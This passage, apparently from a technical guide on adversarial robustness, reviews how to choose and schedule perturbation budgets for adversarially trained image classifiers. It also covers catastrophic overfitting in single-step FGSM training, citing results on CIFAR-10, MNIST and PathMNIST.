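The final budget should reflect what an attacker could plausibly do, and its unit matters as much as its size. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) measure perturbations by Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how much brightness an attacker moves and how far. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a small change by this measure, but it can alter a pixel on a sharp edge by the full brightness range. At a budget of 0.1, enough to move 10% of the image's total brightness by one pixel, their attack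 lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. A team that expects shifted or distorted pictures needs a budget for those changes, because even 16/255 per pixel does not cover a one-pixel shift.

The correct answer sets an upper limit. If two images of different classes differ by less than 2ε at every pixel, an attacker can turn both into the same picture halfway between them, and no classifier can label that picture correctly for both. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, calculated the limit for two simple kinds of data. In one, the inputs of each class scatter evenly around a centre with standard deviation σ, the two centres are a distance D apart, and the attacker can move an input a distance ε in any direction. The lowest possible error under attack is then

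$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2\varepsilon-D}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With D = 4 and σ = 1, this gives:

| Budget | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible error | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 50% |

Each increase of 0.5 in the budget lowers accuracy more than the one before. At a budget of half the distance between the centres, the best classifier does no better than chance.

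In the other kind of data, every pixel is either black or white. An attack does no harm until the budget reaches half the brightness range, because a classifier can round each pixel back to its original value. At half the range, the attacker can make every picture the same grey, and the error jumps to 50%. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is close to this case. This helps explain why researchers can train digit classifiers at budgets of 0.3 or 0.4 of the range, while a budget of 16/255, or about 0.06, is very hard on CIFAR-10.

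Photographs don't follow either formula. Shaeiri and colleagues also prove that finding the best robust classifier is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known even when the data distribution is known exactly. In practice, people have to judge where labels change. A team can attack its best model at several budgets, show the results to people who haven't seen the originals, and count how often they give the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that even at 8/255, the original label no longer fit about one attacked image in ten.

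The team should repeat this check as the model improves. Shaeiri and colleagues saw that attacks on a digit classifier trained at 0.4 erased the digit more precisely than attacks on one trained at 0.3. Attacks on a weak model can succeed without changing the parts of a picture that people use to recognize it, so an early check may make a budget look safer than it is.

A larger budget also lowers clean accuracy. Shaeiri and colleagues took CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255 and trained them for five more epochs (passes through the training data) at a larger budget. They tested each network with 200-step PGD:

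| Training budget | Clean accuracy | At 8/255 | At 16/255 | At 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Raising the budget to 16/255 increased accuracy by 14 points against attacks of that size and reduced it by 12 points on clean images. If errors on attacked and clean inputs matter equally, the change is worthwhile only when attackers have altered more than 12/26, or 46%, of the inputs. If an error on an attacked input does five times as much harm, this break-even share drops to about 15%. If the errors matter equally but attackers never go beyond 8/255, the gain is only three points and the break-even share is 80%. A stronger test attack would probably reduce the measured gains and raise all three shares. Part of the loss in clean accuracy may come from the extra training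 itself, which left out the data augmentation (random changes such as flips and crops) used earlier.

These figures make training at 32/255 hard to justify. The network lost 54 points of clean accuracy and got only 16% right at that budget, where guessing would give 10%.

### Why a large budget can stall training

A budget that a model can eventually handle may still be too large at the start of training. Suppose a classifier multiplies a single input by a weight w, and an example from class +1 has the value 0.3. At a budget of 0.2, the worst-case margin is 0.1w for positive w, so training can widen the margin by increasing w. At a budget of 0.5, the worst-case margin is −0.2w for positive w and −0.8|w| for negative w. The best weight is then zero, and the classifier gives every input the same answer.

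Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, prove that the same thing happens to any linear classifier once the budget is large enough. A classifier that always divides its probability equally among ten classes has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so a training loss that stays near this value is a warning that the budget is too large for the current weights.

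The proof does not cover deep networks, but the researchers saw similar behaviour when they trained networks on CIFAR-10 at several budgets. During the first 2,000 updates, larger budgets produced smaller gradients, the weights moved away from their starting values more slowly, and the training error took longer to fall. Late in training the pattern reversed, and at large budgets the gradients stayed large and the weights kept fluctuating.

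The late trouble arises because the worst adversarial example depends on the weights and can change abruptly. For two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues derive the bound

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\;\le\;A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon B$$

where L_ε is the average loss under attack, and A and B limit how fast the gradient can change with the weights and with the input. The first term vanishes as the two sets of weights get closer. The second does not, because a tiny change in the weights can send the worst perturbation from one side of the allowed range to the other, a distance of up to 2ε. Doubling the budget doubles the size of the possible jump.

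They checked this by moving a trained network's weights slightly in opposite directions and comparing the resulting perturbations. Moving the weights along a random direction barely changed the perturbations, but moving them along the direction where the loss curves most sharply changed the perturbations a great deal and raised robust error.

Narrow networks can fail to train at all. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. A unit that always outputs zero is immune to perturbations, so adversarial training tends to favour such units. If every unit in a layer always outputs zero, the later layers receive no information about the image and the earlier ones stop learning. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, the narrowest networks failed to train at a constant budget but did well when the budget rose gradually.

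Results from Shaeiri and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can be the main obstacle. Their MNIST training loss did not fall for budgets above about 0.35, and changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or PGD settings made little difference. Starting from an ordinarily trained network did not help either. But when they started from a network adversarially trained at 0.3, five epochs at 0.4 raised robust accuracy at 0.4 from 15% to 90%, with 98% clean accuracy. Good weights for 0.4 therefore existed, but training could not reach them from a random start. The 16% result on CIFAR-10 at 32/255 does not provide similar evidence that good weights exist for that budget.

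### Warm-up and periodic schedules

A warm-up schedule starts with a small or zero budget and raises it during training. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues compare a linear and a cosine version:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}(d)=\varepsilon_{\min}+(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\frac{d}{D}$$

$$\varepsilon_{\text{cos}}(d)=\varepsilon_{\min}+\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min}}{2}\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)$$

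Here d is the current epoch and D is the length of the schedule. If the result exceeds the target budget, training uses the target instead. For CIFAR-10 they set the minimum to 0, the maximum to 16/255 and the target to 8/255, so both versions reach the target halfway through. Over 100 epochs, the budgets are:

| Epoch | 10 | 25 | 40 | 50 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.6/255 | 4/255 | 6.4/255 | 8/255 |
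| Cosine | 0.4/255 | 2.3/255 | 5.5/255 | 8/255 |

The cosine version spends longer at very small budgets and then rises faster.

Periodic adversarial scheduling, the periodic version, returns the budget and the learning rate (the size of each weight update) to their starting values after epochs 100 and 150 of a 200-epoch run. It saves a model at the end of each of the three periods and combines the predictions of all three. The table shows results for ResNet-18 at 8/255. Robust accuracy is the lower of two results from AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run with two different losses.

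| Budget during training | Models combined | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 81.38% | 42.74% |
| Cosine warm-up | 1 | 81.57% | 43.84% |
| Linear warm-up | 1 | 81.45% | 44.31% |
| Constant | 3 | 79.00% | 49.02% |
| Cosine warm-up | 3 | 80.10% | 49.46% |
| Linear warm-up | 3 | 79.74% | 49.32% |

Most of the periodic method's improvement comes from resetting the learning rate and combining three models, which raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points with a constant budget. Adding budget warm-up gained at most another 0.4 points, though warm-up by itself gained 1.1 to 1.6 points in a single model. The periodic method needs no extra training time, but each prediction requires running three networks instead of one.

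Warm-up had a different effect on VGG, another standard image network. Linear warm-up raised clean accuracy from 71.75% to 76.44% but barely changed robust accuracy. Cosine warm-up was slightly worse than a constant budget under one of the AutoPGD attacks, although the difference was within the variation between runs.

At the large MNIST budget of 0.4, warm-up improved clean and robust accuracy and allowed training to work at a wider range of learning rates. Gradually raising the learning rate instead did not have the same effect, and some of those runs failed to train. Warm-up therefore seems most useful when a constant budget makes training unstable. A team that already trains reliably at 8/255 should expect a modest gain.

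### Strengthening the attack at a fixed budget

A schedule can also make early training easier by weakening the search while keeping the budget fixed. Curriculum adversarial training does this by starting with few PGD steps and adding more over time, much like Howe and colleagues' schedule for text attacks.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, object that the number of steps is a poor measure of how good an adversarial example is. After the same number of steps, PGD may have nearly finished on one image and have far to go on another. They instead measure how much further the attack could raise the loss:

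$$c(x')=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1-\langle x'-x,\;g\rangle$$

Here x is the original image, x′ the attacked one, g the gradient of the loss at x′, and ‖g‖₁ the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. The first term estimates the largest rise in loss the budget allows if the gradient stays constant, and the second is the part of that rise the current perturbation already accounts for.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget is 0.1 and the gradient is (3, −1). The first term is 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. For a perturbation of (0.1, 0.05), the second term is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so c = 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. Changing the second pixel's perturbation to −0.1 reduces c to 0, which means the attack has converged.

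During training, PGD stops on each image as soon as c reaches a threshold that becomes stricter with every epoch t:

$$c_t=\max\Big(c_{\max}-\frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\;0\Big)$$

For CIFAR-10, c_max is 0.5 and T′ is 100, so the threshold is 0.5 at the start, 0.25 at epoch 50, and 0 for the last 20 of 120 epochs. The inequality in the published algorithm's stopping condition is reversed. As printed, the algorithm would keep attacking images that have already converged and stop attacking the others.

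Wang, Ma and colleagues compared the schedules on a wide network at 8/255. The last column is for the C&W attack, which here uses PGD to raise a wrong class's score above the correct class's.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD throughout | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| More PGD steps over time | 77.43% | 57.17% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
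| Convergence threshold | 85.03% | 63.53% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The convergence threshold did better than the step-count curriculum on every measure, but its advantage over full PGD training shrank from 7.4 points against FGSM to 2.9 against PGD and only 0.5 against C&W. The study predates AutoAttack, so it is unclear whether any of the gain would remain under a stronger test. On a small network, both schedules raised clean accuracy by about six points, but only the convergence threshold improved accuracy against C&W.

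The advantage also shrank when the researchers trained and tested at 2/255, probably because a network can handle full PGD at such a small budget from the start. Using FGSM instead of PGD for the first 20 epochs at 8/255 also improved the final robustness, which suggests that a team can get some of the benefit without computing c.

### When a rising budget does not work

Shaeiri and colleagues raised the budget gradually on both of their datasets. On MNIST, they started from zero and added 0.01 per epoch. The resulting network had 98% clean accuracy and 91% robust accuracy at 0.4, about the same as the network whose budget went straight from 0.3 to 0.4. The training loss jumped when the budget became too large, so they could tell when to stop.

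They tested several schedules on CIFAR-10, including linear and exponential ones, but the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. The main paper gives no accuracies for these runs, so we can't tell from it how large the failure was or at which budget it began. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues found modest gains with linear warm-up, but their target was only 8/255, so the two results don't conflict. The CIFAR-10 result shows that a schedule that works on digits may fail on photographs, and that raising the budget slowly does not remove the need to choose a reachable final budget.

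A weak attack can make a network look robust at a budget where robustness is impossible. At an even larger MNIST budget of 0.5, half the brightness range, robust accuracy should be no better than guessing. Yet a network trained at that budget had 80% accuracy against PGD with the training settings. PGD with 1,000 smaller steps lowered this to 30%, and a version that used the actual gradient instead of only its signs lowered it to between 14% and 20%. The same kinds of attack hardly affected the network trained at 0.4.

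With any schedule, the team can test the model once at a budget where robustness is impossible. If accuracy is well above chance, the attack is too weak. Robust accuracy should also never rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. If a model scores higher at 6/255 than at 4/255, the attack at 6/255 has missed adversarial examples that the attack at 4/255 found.

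The search also has to grow with the budget. Shaeiri and colleagues set the number of PGD steps to 2.5 times the budget divided by the step size. With a step size of 2/255, they use 10 steps at 8/255, 20 at 16/255 and 40 at 32/255, so doubling the budget doubles the attack's computation. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues use 10 steps on CIFAR-10 and make each step a quarter of the budget, which keeps the computation constant but searches a larger region more coarsely. A developer who leaves both the number and the size of the steps unchanged may raise the budget without making the attack much more damaging. Single-step attacks are riskier still, because training against them can collapse at large budgets.

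### A different budget for each example

All these schedules give every image in an epoch the same budget. Some images lie so close to the decision boundary that a change of 2/255 makes the model misclassify them, while the model still classifies others correctly after a change of 12/255. Several methods therefore set the budget separately for each image.

Friendly adversarial training stops PGD soon after the model misclassifies an image, so fragile images usually get small perturbations, while robust ones get the full search within the usual limit. In the earlier ResNet-18 comparison, this raised clean accuracy but slightly reduced robustness.

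Margin maximisation looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image and trains at that distance, so robust images can receive more than 8/255. Instance-adaptive training starts with a large budget for each image and adjusts it according to whether PGD succeeds. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) points out that these searches can take a lot of computation, and that instance-adaptive training, in its own published results, is less accurate under PGD than ordinary adversarial training.

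Wong and colleagues use a related search for their brightness-moving attack. When testing on CIFAR-10, they start at a budget of 0.001 and multiply it by 1.17 at intervals until the attack succeeds or the budget reaches 0.53. In training, they use a shorter search and train on the first adversarial example it finds. Training this way raised accuracy at a budget of 0.1 from 3% to 76%, with 80.7% clean accuracy. They did not compare it with training at a fixed budget, so the result does not show how much the growing budget contributed. The search also finds the smallest successful budget for each test image, which the team can use to calculate robust accuracy at every budget in the range.

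Fakorede and colleagues avoid the search by calculating each budget from the model's output on the clean image. Their margin rule is

$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{8}{255}\;e^{\alpha\,m_i}$$

where m_i is the probabilistic margin that Wang, Liu and colleagues used for weighting, measured here on the clean image, and α controls how much the budgets vary. An image on the decision boundary gets 8/255, a misclassified one gets less, and a confidently classified one gets more. With α = 0.58, their value for ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, budgets range from 4.5/255 to 14.3/255.

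They reason that the same perturbation raises the loss less on images the model already finds easy. In a linear classifier with logistic loss, for example, lowering a margin from 3 to 2 raises the loss by 0.08, while lowering one from −1 to −2 raises it by 0.81. Easy images therefore need a larger perturbation to have a comparable influence on training. In a deep network, the same budget can shift the margins of two images by very different amounts, so the loss may not always rise less on the easier image.

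Fakorede and colleagues also propose a second rule, which replaces the margin with a measure of how far the other probabilities lie from that of the correct class:

$$s_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\big(p_k(x_i)-p_y(x_i)\big)^2}$$

Here p_k is the probability the model gives to class k, y is the correct class, and C is the number of classes. Because s is never negative, this rule always assigns a budget of at least 8/255.

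The methods can treat the same image very differently. In the following illustration, the model splits its probability between the correct class and one wrong class out of ten. The sizes of the smallest successful perturbations are hypothetical, and α is 0.58 for the margin rule and 0.62 for the spread rule.

| | Misclassified image | Fragile image | Robust image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
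| Smallest successful perturbation | 0 | 3/255 | 12/255 |
| Fixed budget | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Friendly training, stopping at once | 0 | About 3/255 | 8/255 |
| Margin maximisation | 0 | 3/255 | 12/255 |
| Margin rule | 5.0/255 | 8.5/255 | 12.7/255 |
| Spread rule | 9.4/255 | 10.9/255 | 13.5/255 |

All the adaptive methods give the robust image at least as large a perturbation as the fragile one, but they differ on the misclassified image. The margin rule cuts that image's budget to 5.0/255, while the spread rule raises it to 9.4/255. The spread is smallest when the model divides its probability equally among all classes, so the spread rule treats a confidently misclassified image as less vulnerable than one the model is completely uncertain about. This matters if some of the confident mistakes are actually correct predictions on mislabeled images.

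GAIRAT and the margin-weighting method go the other way from all of these. They attack every image at the full budget and then give fragile images more weight in the loss. Fakorede and colleagues compared several approaches on a wide CIFAR-10 network:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 86.21% | 51.92% |
| Margin maximisation | 86.29% | 44.52% |
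| GAIRAT | 85.41% | 42.29% |
| Margin weighting | 86.81% | 47.11% |
| Margin rule for budgets | 86.82% | 54.16% |
| Spread rule for budgets | 86.09% | 54.08% |

Margin maximisation gives fragile images smaller budgets and robust images larger ones, but its accuracy is still seven points below that of ordinary training, so varying budgets this way is not enough by itself. A developer who relied on twenty-step PGD would have seen a small improvement instead, because margin maximisation had 57.12% accuracy under that attack. Both newer rules beat ordinary training by about two points under AutoAttack, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The margin rule also gained one to two points under two attacks that do not use the network's gradients, which makes gradient masking a less likely explanation for its improvement.

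However, unlike the ordinary network, these networks trained at 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs, before Fakorede and colleagues introduced the individual budgets. Some of the gain may come from starting at 4/255, or from training on many images at budgets above the test budget. Shaeiri and colleagues' extra training at 16/255 also raised PGD accuracy at 8/255 by three points, although clean accuracy fell by much more. A fair test would train two more networks at 4/255 for the same 80 epochs, then continue one at a fixed 8/255 and the other at a fixed budget equal to the average of the individual ones.

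The newer rules also shift the largest perturbations to the images that the model classifies best. At 14/255, some of those images may no longer match their labels. A team using such a rule should include images with the largest budgets in its label check.

### A schedule from 2/255 to 8/255

Most of this evidence, including the warm-up and convergence schedules and the individual budgets, comes from budget changes between epochs of one training run, with new adversarial examples for every batch. Shaeiri and colleagues came closest to testing separate retraining cycles when they trained a finished network for five more epochs at a larger budget, but they also generated new examples throughout instead of reusing a stored pool from the earlier budget.

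A pooled example made at 2/255 is still allowed when the budget rises to 8/255, but the retrained model will probably classify it correctly. If the team later lowers the budget, some stored examples will exceed the new limit. Recording each example's budget lets the team set those aside and check how much of the pool comes from the early, low-budget cycles.

Suppose a team plans cycles at 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. It uses ten PGD steps of a quarter of the budget to make training examples. After each cycle, it runs a stronger test attack on the same held-out images at the previous, current and final budgets. For the first stage, the previous budget is zero, so that test measures clean accuracy. The team then applies these rules in order, with thresholds that are only illustrative:

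1. If accuracy at the previous or final budget is more than 3 points below its best value so far, step back. Restore the weights from before the cycle and try half the increase.
2. If accuracy at the current budget rose by at least 1 point during the cycle, hold the budget for another cycle.
3. Otherwise, raise the budget, or end the schedule if it is already at 8/255.

With made-up results, the first eight cycles could go as follows. Each cell shows accuracy before and after the cycle.

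| Cycle | Current budget | At previous budget | At current budget | At 8/255 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/255 | 94% → 92% | 20% → 74% | 0% → 15% | Hold |
| 2 | 2/255 | 92% → 92% | 74% → 74.5% | 15% → 16% | Raise |
| 3 | 4/255 | 74.5% → 76% | 50% → 59% | 16% → 29% | Hold |
| 4 | 4/255 | 76% → 76% | 59% → 59.5% | 29% → 30% | Raise |
| 5 | 6/255 | 59.5% → 55% | 43% → 45% | 30% → 31% | Step back |
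| 6 | 5/255 | 59.5% → 59% | 51% → 54% | 30% → 34% | Hold |
| 7 | 5/255 | 59% → 59.5% | 54% → 54.5% | 34% → 35% | Raise |
| 8 | 6/255 | 54.5% → 54.5% | 48% → 50% | 35% → 38% | Hold |

In cycle 5, accuracy improved at 6/255 and 8/255 but fell by 4.5 points at 4/255. The team restored the weights from cycle 4 and trained at 5/255, which kept the earlier robustness and led to a better result at 8/255. A team that cares only about attacks at the final budget could drop the condition on the previous budget and continue from cycle 5.

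After the first stage, none of the three tests measures clean accuracy, so the team should set a separate minimum for it, such as 85%. A test set of several thousand images would also make decisions about the budget more reliable. With only 1,000 images, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is larger than the 1-point threshold for holding.

The gradual schedule should also be compared with a simpler baseline that starts at 8/255 and uses the same total number of attack steps and training examples. On ResNet-18, warm-up gained less than two points over a constant 8/255, so a schedule that takes ten cycles to reach 8/255 could easily do worse than training at 8/255 for all ten.

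## Overfitting to the training attack

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found that single-step training on ImageNet gave classifiers no real protection against iterative attacks. Researchers have since described two other failures that also leave a network with poor robustness at the end of training. Accuracy curves recorded during training tell the three apart:

- In attack-specific robustness, accuracy against the training attack rises, but accuracy against longer or different attacks is low from the start.
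- In catastrophic overfitting, both rise together at first. Then accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses, usually within one epoch, while accuracy against the single-step training attack stays high.
- In robust overfitting, the gap is between two sets of images under the same attack. Robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising while robust accuracy on test images slowly falls.

Final scores alone can't show whether a network lost its robustness to longer attacks or never had any. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network at 16/255 that ended with 76.62% accuracy against FGSM and 0.00% against ten-step PGD (PGD-10). An earlier checkpoint had 26.01% accuracy against PGD-10, so the network had gained some robustness and lost it. After a collapse like this, a team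 can return to the earlier checkpoint, but a network that never resisted longer attacks needs a different training attack.

### How catastrophic overfitting develops

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Chao Pan trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. From one checkpoint to the next, accuracy against PGD-10 dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. In a run with a checkpoint every 25 batches, the collapse took 75 batches.

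Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, explain the collapse by the shape of the loss around each image:

1. Early in training, the loss rises almost in a straight line in the FGSM direction. One full step of 8/255 therefore lands close to the worst point.
2. Every attacked training image lies at about that distance from its original. The network can lower its training loss by correcting its answers at that distance without correcting them in between.
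3. The loss surface bends. The loss now rises over the first part of the step and falls again before the end, so the full step overshoots the peak.
4. Some attacked images end up with a lower loss than the originals. Training on them is much like training on clean images, and PGD's smaller steps can still find the errors in between.

The effect is easy to see when FGSM runs at several test budgets. Teymourian and colleagues compared a collapsed FGSM-trained network with a PGD-trained one on CIFAR-10:

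| Training and test attack | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-trained, tested with FGSM | 38.17% | 91.33% | 58.07% | 49.33% | 41.18% |
| FGSM-trained, tested with PGD | 0.19% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| PGD-trained, tested with FGSM | 70.87% | 64.14% | 50.86% | 40.66% | 31.47% |
| PGD-trained, tested with PGD | 70.50% | 63.10% | 45.94% | 30.32% | 16.96% |

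The collapsed network's FGSM accuracy rises from 38% at 3/255 to 91% at 5/255. Since true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, running FGSM at a few budgets below the training budget is a quick test for a collapse. A short PGD attack is a poor substitute. After the collapse in Pan's runs, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD broke the network.

Warning signs appear only shortly before the collapse. Pan compared the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack using their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. No statistic he computed once per epoch was a consistent warning sign.

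Teymourian and colleagues measure the cosine between the gradient used to build an attacked image and the gradient at that image. This adds almost no computation because training already computes nearly all of both gradients. In their FGSM run, the cosine began to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

### Random starts, larger noise and gradient alignment

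Most remedies vary the distance between the original and the attacked image, or keep the loss surface from curving. With a budget ε of 8/255, FGSM with a random start adds noise of up to ε to each pixel value, takes a step of 10/255 and clips the total change to ε. N-FGSM starts with noise of up to 2ε, takes a step of ε and doesn't clip the result, so it can change a pixel value by up to 24/255. A team that uses it should check that the labels of its training images are still correct after changes that large.

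Gradient alignment adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big)$$

Here η is random noise within the budget and λ is usually 0.2. The penalty is zero if the gradients at the two points have the same direction and 0.4 if they are opposite. A small penalty means the loss is nearly linear around the image, so a single step approximates a longer search well. Computing the extra gradient slows each update.

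Pan reports benchmark results for these methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, random starts gave 43.09% accuracy, N-FGSM 47.77% and gradient alignment 47.99%. The standard deviation was 5.33 points with random starts and about half a point for the other two, so some random-start runs did much worse than the average. Plain FGSM reached 37.28% only because the benchmark keeps a running average of the weights, and that average had not fully collapsed.

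These results don't carry over to larger budgets. Zhao and colleagues tested random-start FGSM and gradient alignment at 16/255, and each collapsed in all three runs. The best gradient-alignment checkpoint had 33.12% accuracy against PGD-10, and the final one had 0.00%.

### Adaptive step sizes

An adaptive method shortens the attack step when the loss surface bends. If s₀ is the slope of the loss at the start of the step and s₁ the slope after a trial step of size α, and the slope falls steadily, the loss peaks at

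$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-s_1/s_0}$$

Suppose the slope of the loss is 4 at the start. If it is 3 after a trial step of 2/255, the peak lies at 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8/255, and a full FGSM step of 8/255 lands on it. If the slope is instead 1 after the trial step, the peak lies at about 2.7/255. The loss then returns to its starting value at about 5.3/255, so the full step produces an image with a lower loss than the original.

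Teymourian and colleagues built SORA on this formula. To avoid extra computation, they estimate the slope ratio from earlier batches and replace the α in the numerator with 0.02, or about 5/255. They cap the result at 2ε and draw each pixel value's step at random between zero and that capped value. Like N-FGSM, SORA can change a pixel value by up to three times the budget during training.

They trained four methods on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. ATAS, an older adaptive method, takes smaller steps on images with large gradients. MultiGrad tries three random starts and changes only the pixels where their gradients agree. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy against PGD-10.

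| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.63% / 61.53% | 87.25% / 41.91% | 86.89% / 12.08% | 83.89% / 8.86% |
| MultiGrad | 87.56% / 66.49% | 80.62% / 43.33% | 73.50% / 36.65% | 74.87% / 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 87.40% / 66.44% | 79.05% / 48.73% | 69.36% / 37.54% | 61.20% / 29.23% |
| SORA | 87.85% / 66.86% | 79.90% / 48.64% | 72.18% / 37.32% | 67.66% / 27.12% |

The columns give the training budget, which was almost certainly also the test budget. If every test had used 8/255, networks trained at 4/255 would have beaten networks trained at 8/255 by about 20 points on that test, which is implausible. The 8/255 column also fits a separate test, in which N-FGSM had 61.35% accuracy at 5/255 and 44.31% at 9/255. Part of the decline from left to right therefore comes from the test getting harder, so the useful comparison is within each column.

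At 4/255, the methods are within about five points of each other under PGD-10. At 16/255, MultiGrad has collapsed completely and ATAS almost completely. ATAS's standard deviation of 9.60 points at 12/255 suggests that some runs had already collapsed there. A method that works at 8/255 may therefore fail when the next cycle raises the budget. N-FGSM is slightly more robust than SORA from 8/255 upwards. At 16/255, it leads by 2.1 points, but SORA's clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher.

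SORA's advantage is clearer on PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of colorectal tissue, where it had 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM had 1.90%. But Teymourian and colleagues chose two of SORA's settings using PathMNIST, and with other settings its accuracy against PGD-10 there ranged from 19.90% to 46.85%. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SORA used its largest step almost throughout, so the adaptive part had little effect.

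Developers use single-step attacks mainly to save time in training loops that attack every batch. In Pan's comparison, the fastest methods trained in 0.7 to 0.8 hours, while ten-step PGD training took about two hours. Single-step attacks save less time when retraining in cycles, because each stored example needs to be attacked only once. Attacking 10,000 images with ten-step PGD takes 100,000 gradient computations, about as many as two ordinary passes through CIFAR-10's training images. Most teams that retrain in cycles can therefore use a multi-step attack and avoid most of this risk.

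### Three explanations of the collapse

The bent loss surface describes what happens around an image. Researchers disagree about which changes inside the network produce it.

In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) attribute catastrophic overfitting to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" in the early layers. They argue that a few large weights let the network recognise FGSM images without learning features that resist other attacks. Lin repeats this explanation in his December 2025 thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*. At a training budget of 16/255, the largest singular values of the early layers, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input, nearly tripled during catastrophic overfitting.

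To test the explanation, Lin and colleagues removed the largest 10% of weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network. FGSM accuracy fell by 22 points and PGD accuracy rose to 2.65%. Removing large weights from late layers had a smaller effect, and removing small weights had almost none. The test shows that FGSM accuracy depends on large weights in the early layers, but it is weaker evidence that those weights caused the collapse, because a network with 2.65% PGD accuracy still has almost no robustness.

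Their remedy perturbs the weights during training so that the network can't rely on particular ones. The perturbation of layer l, out of L layers, has size

$$\lambda_l=\beta\left(1-\Big(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\Big)^{\gamma}\right)$$

where β sets the overall size and γ how quickly it declines. With 17 layers and γ = 1, the first layer gets the full β, the fifth gets 0.44β and the last gets 0.02β.

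Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training data that makes a network give a chosen answer. They propose that FGSM perturbations contain a faint pattern for each class, and that the network learns to predict the label from it. To test this, they add a loss term that favors perturbations that differ from the average for their class. With random-start FGSM at 16/255, this raised final PGD-10 accuracy from 0.00% to 33.99% and AutoAttack accuracy from 0.00% to 14.76%.

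That result fits the explanation, but many other penalties also prevent the collapse, so it can't show that the pattern is the cause. The researchers also found that perturbations from different classes overlapped almost completely after the collapse, which complicates the explanation. They respond that the class pattern is only a small component. The added term, as printed, depends on the sign of a gradient. The sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so anyone reproducing the test needs a smooth substitute.

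Zhao and colleagues also found that collapsed networks contain unusually large weights, and they designed a penalty that targets only those weights. This penalty kept training stable in all three runs, with a final accuracy of 36.21% against PGD-10, while an ordinary penalty on all weights failed. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch also restored stable training, but the collapse tended to come back.

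Pan asks why training doesn't undo the collapse. He keeps an exponential moving average of the weights:

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w$$

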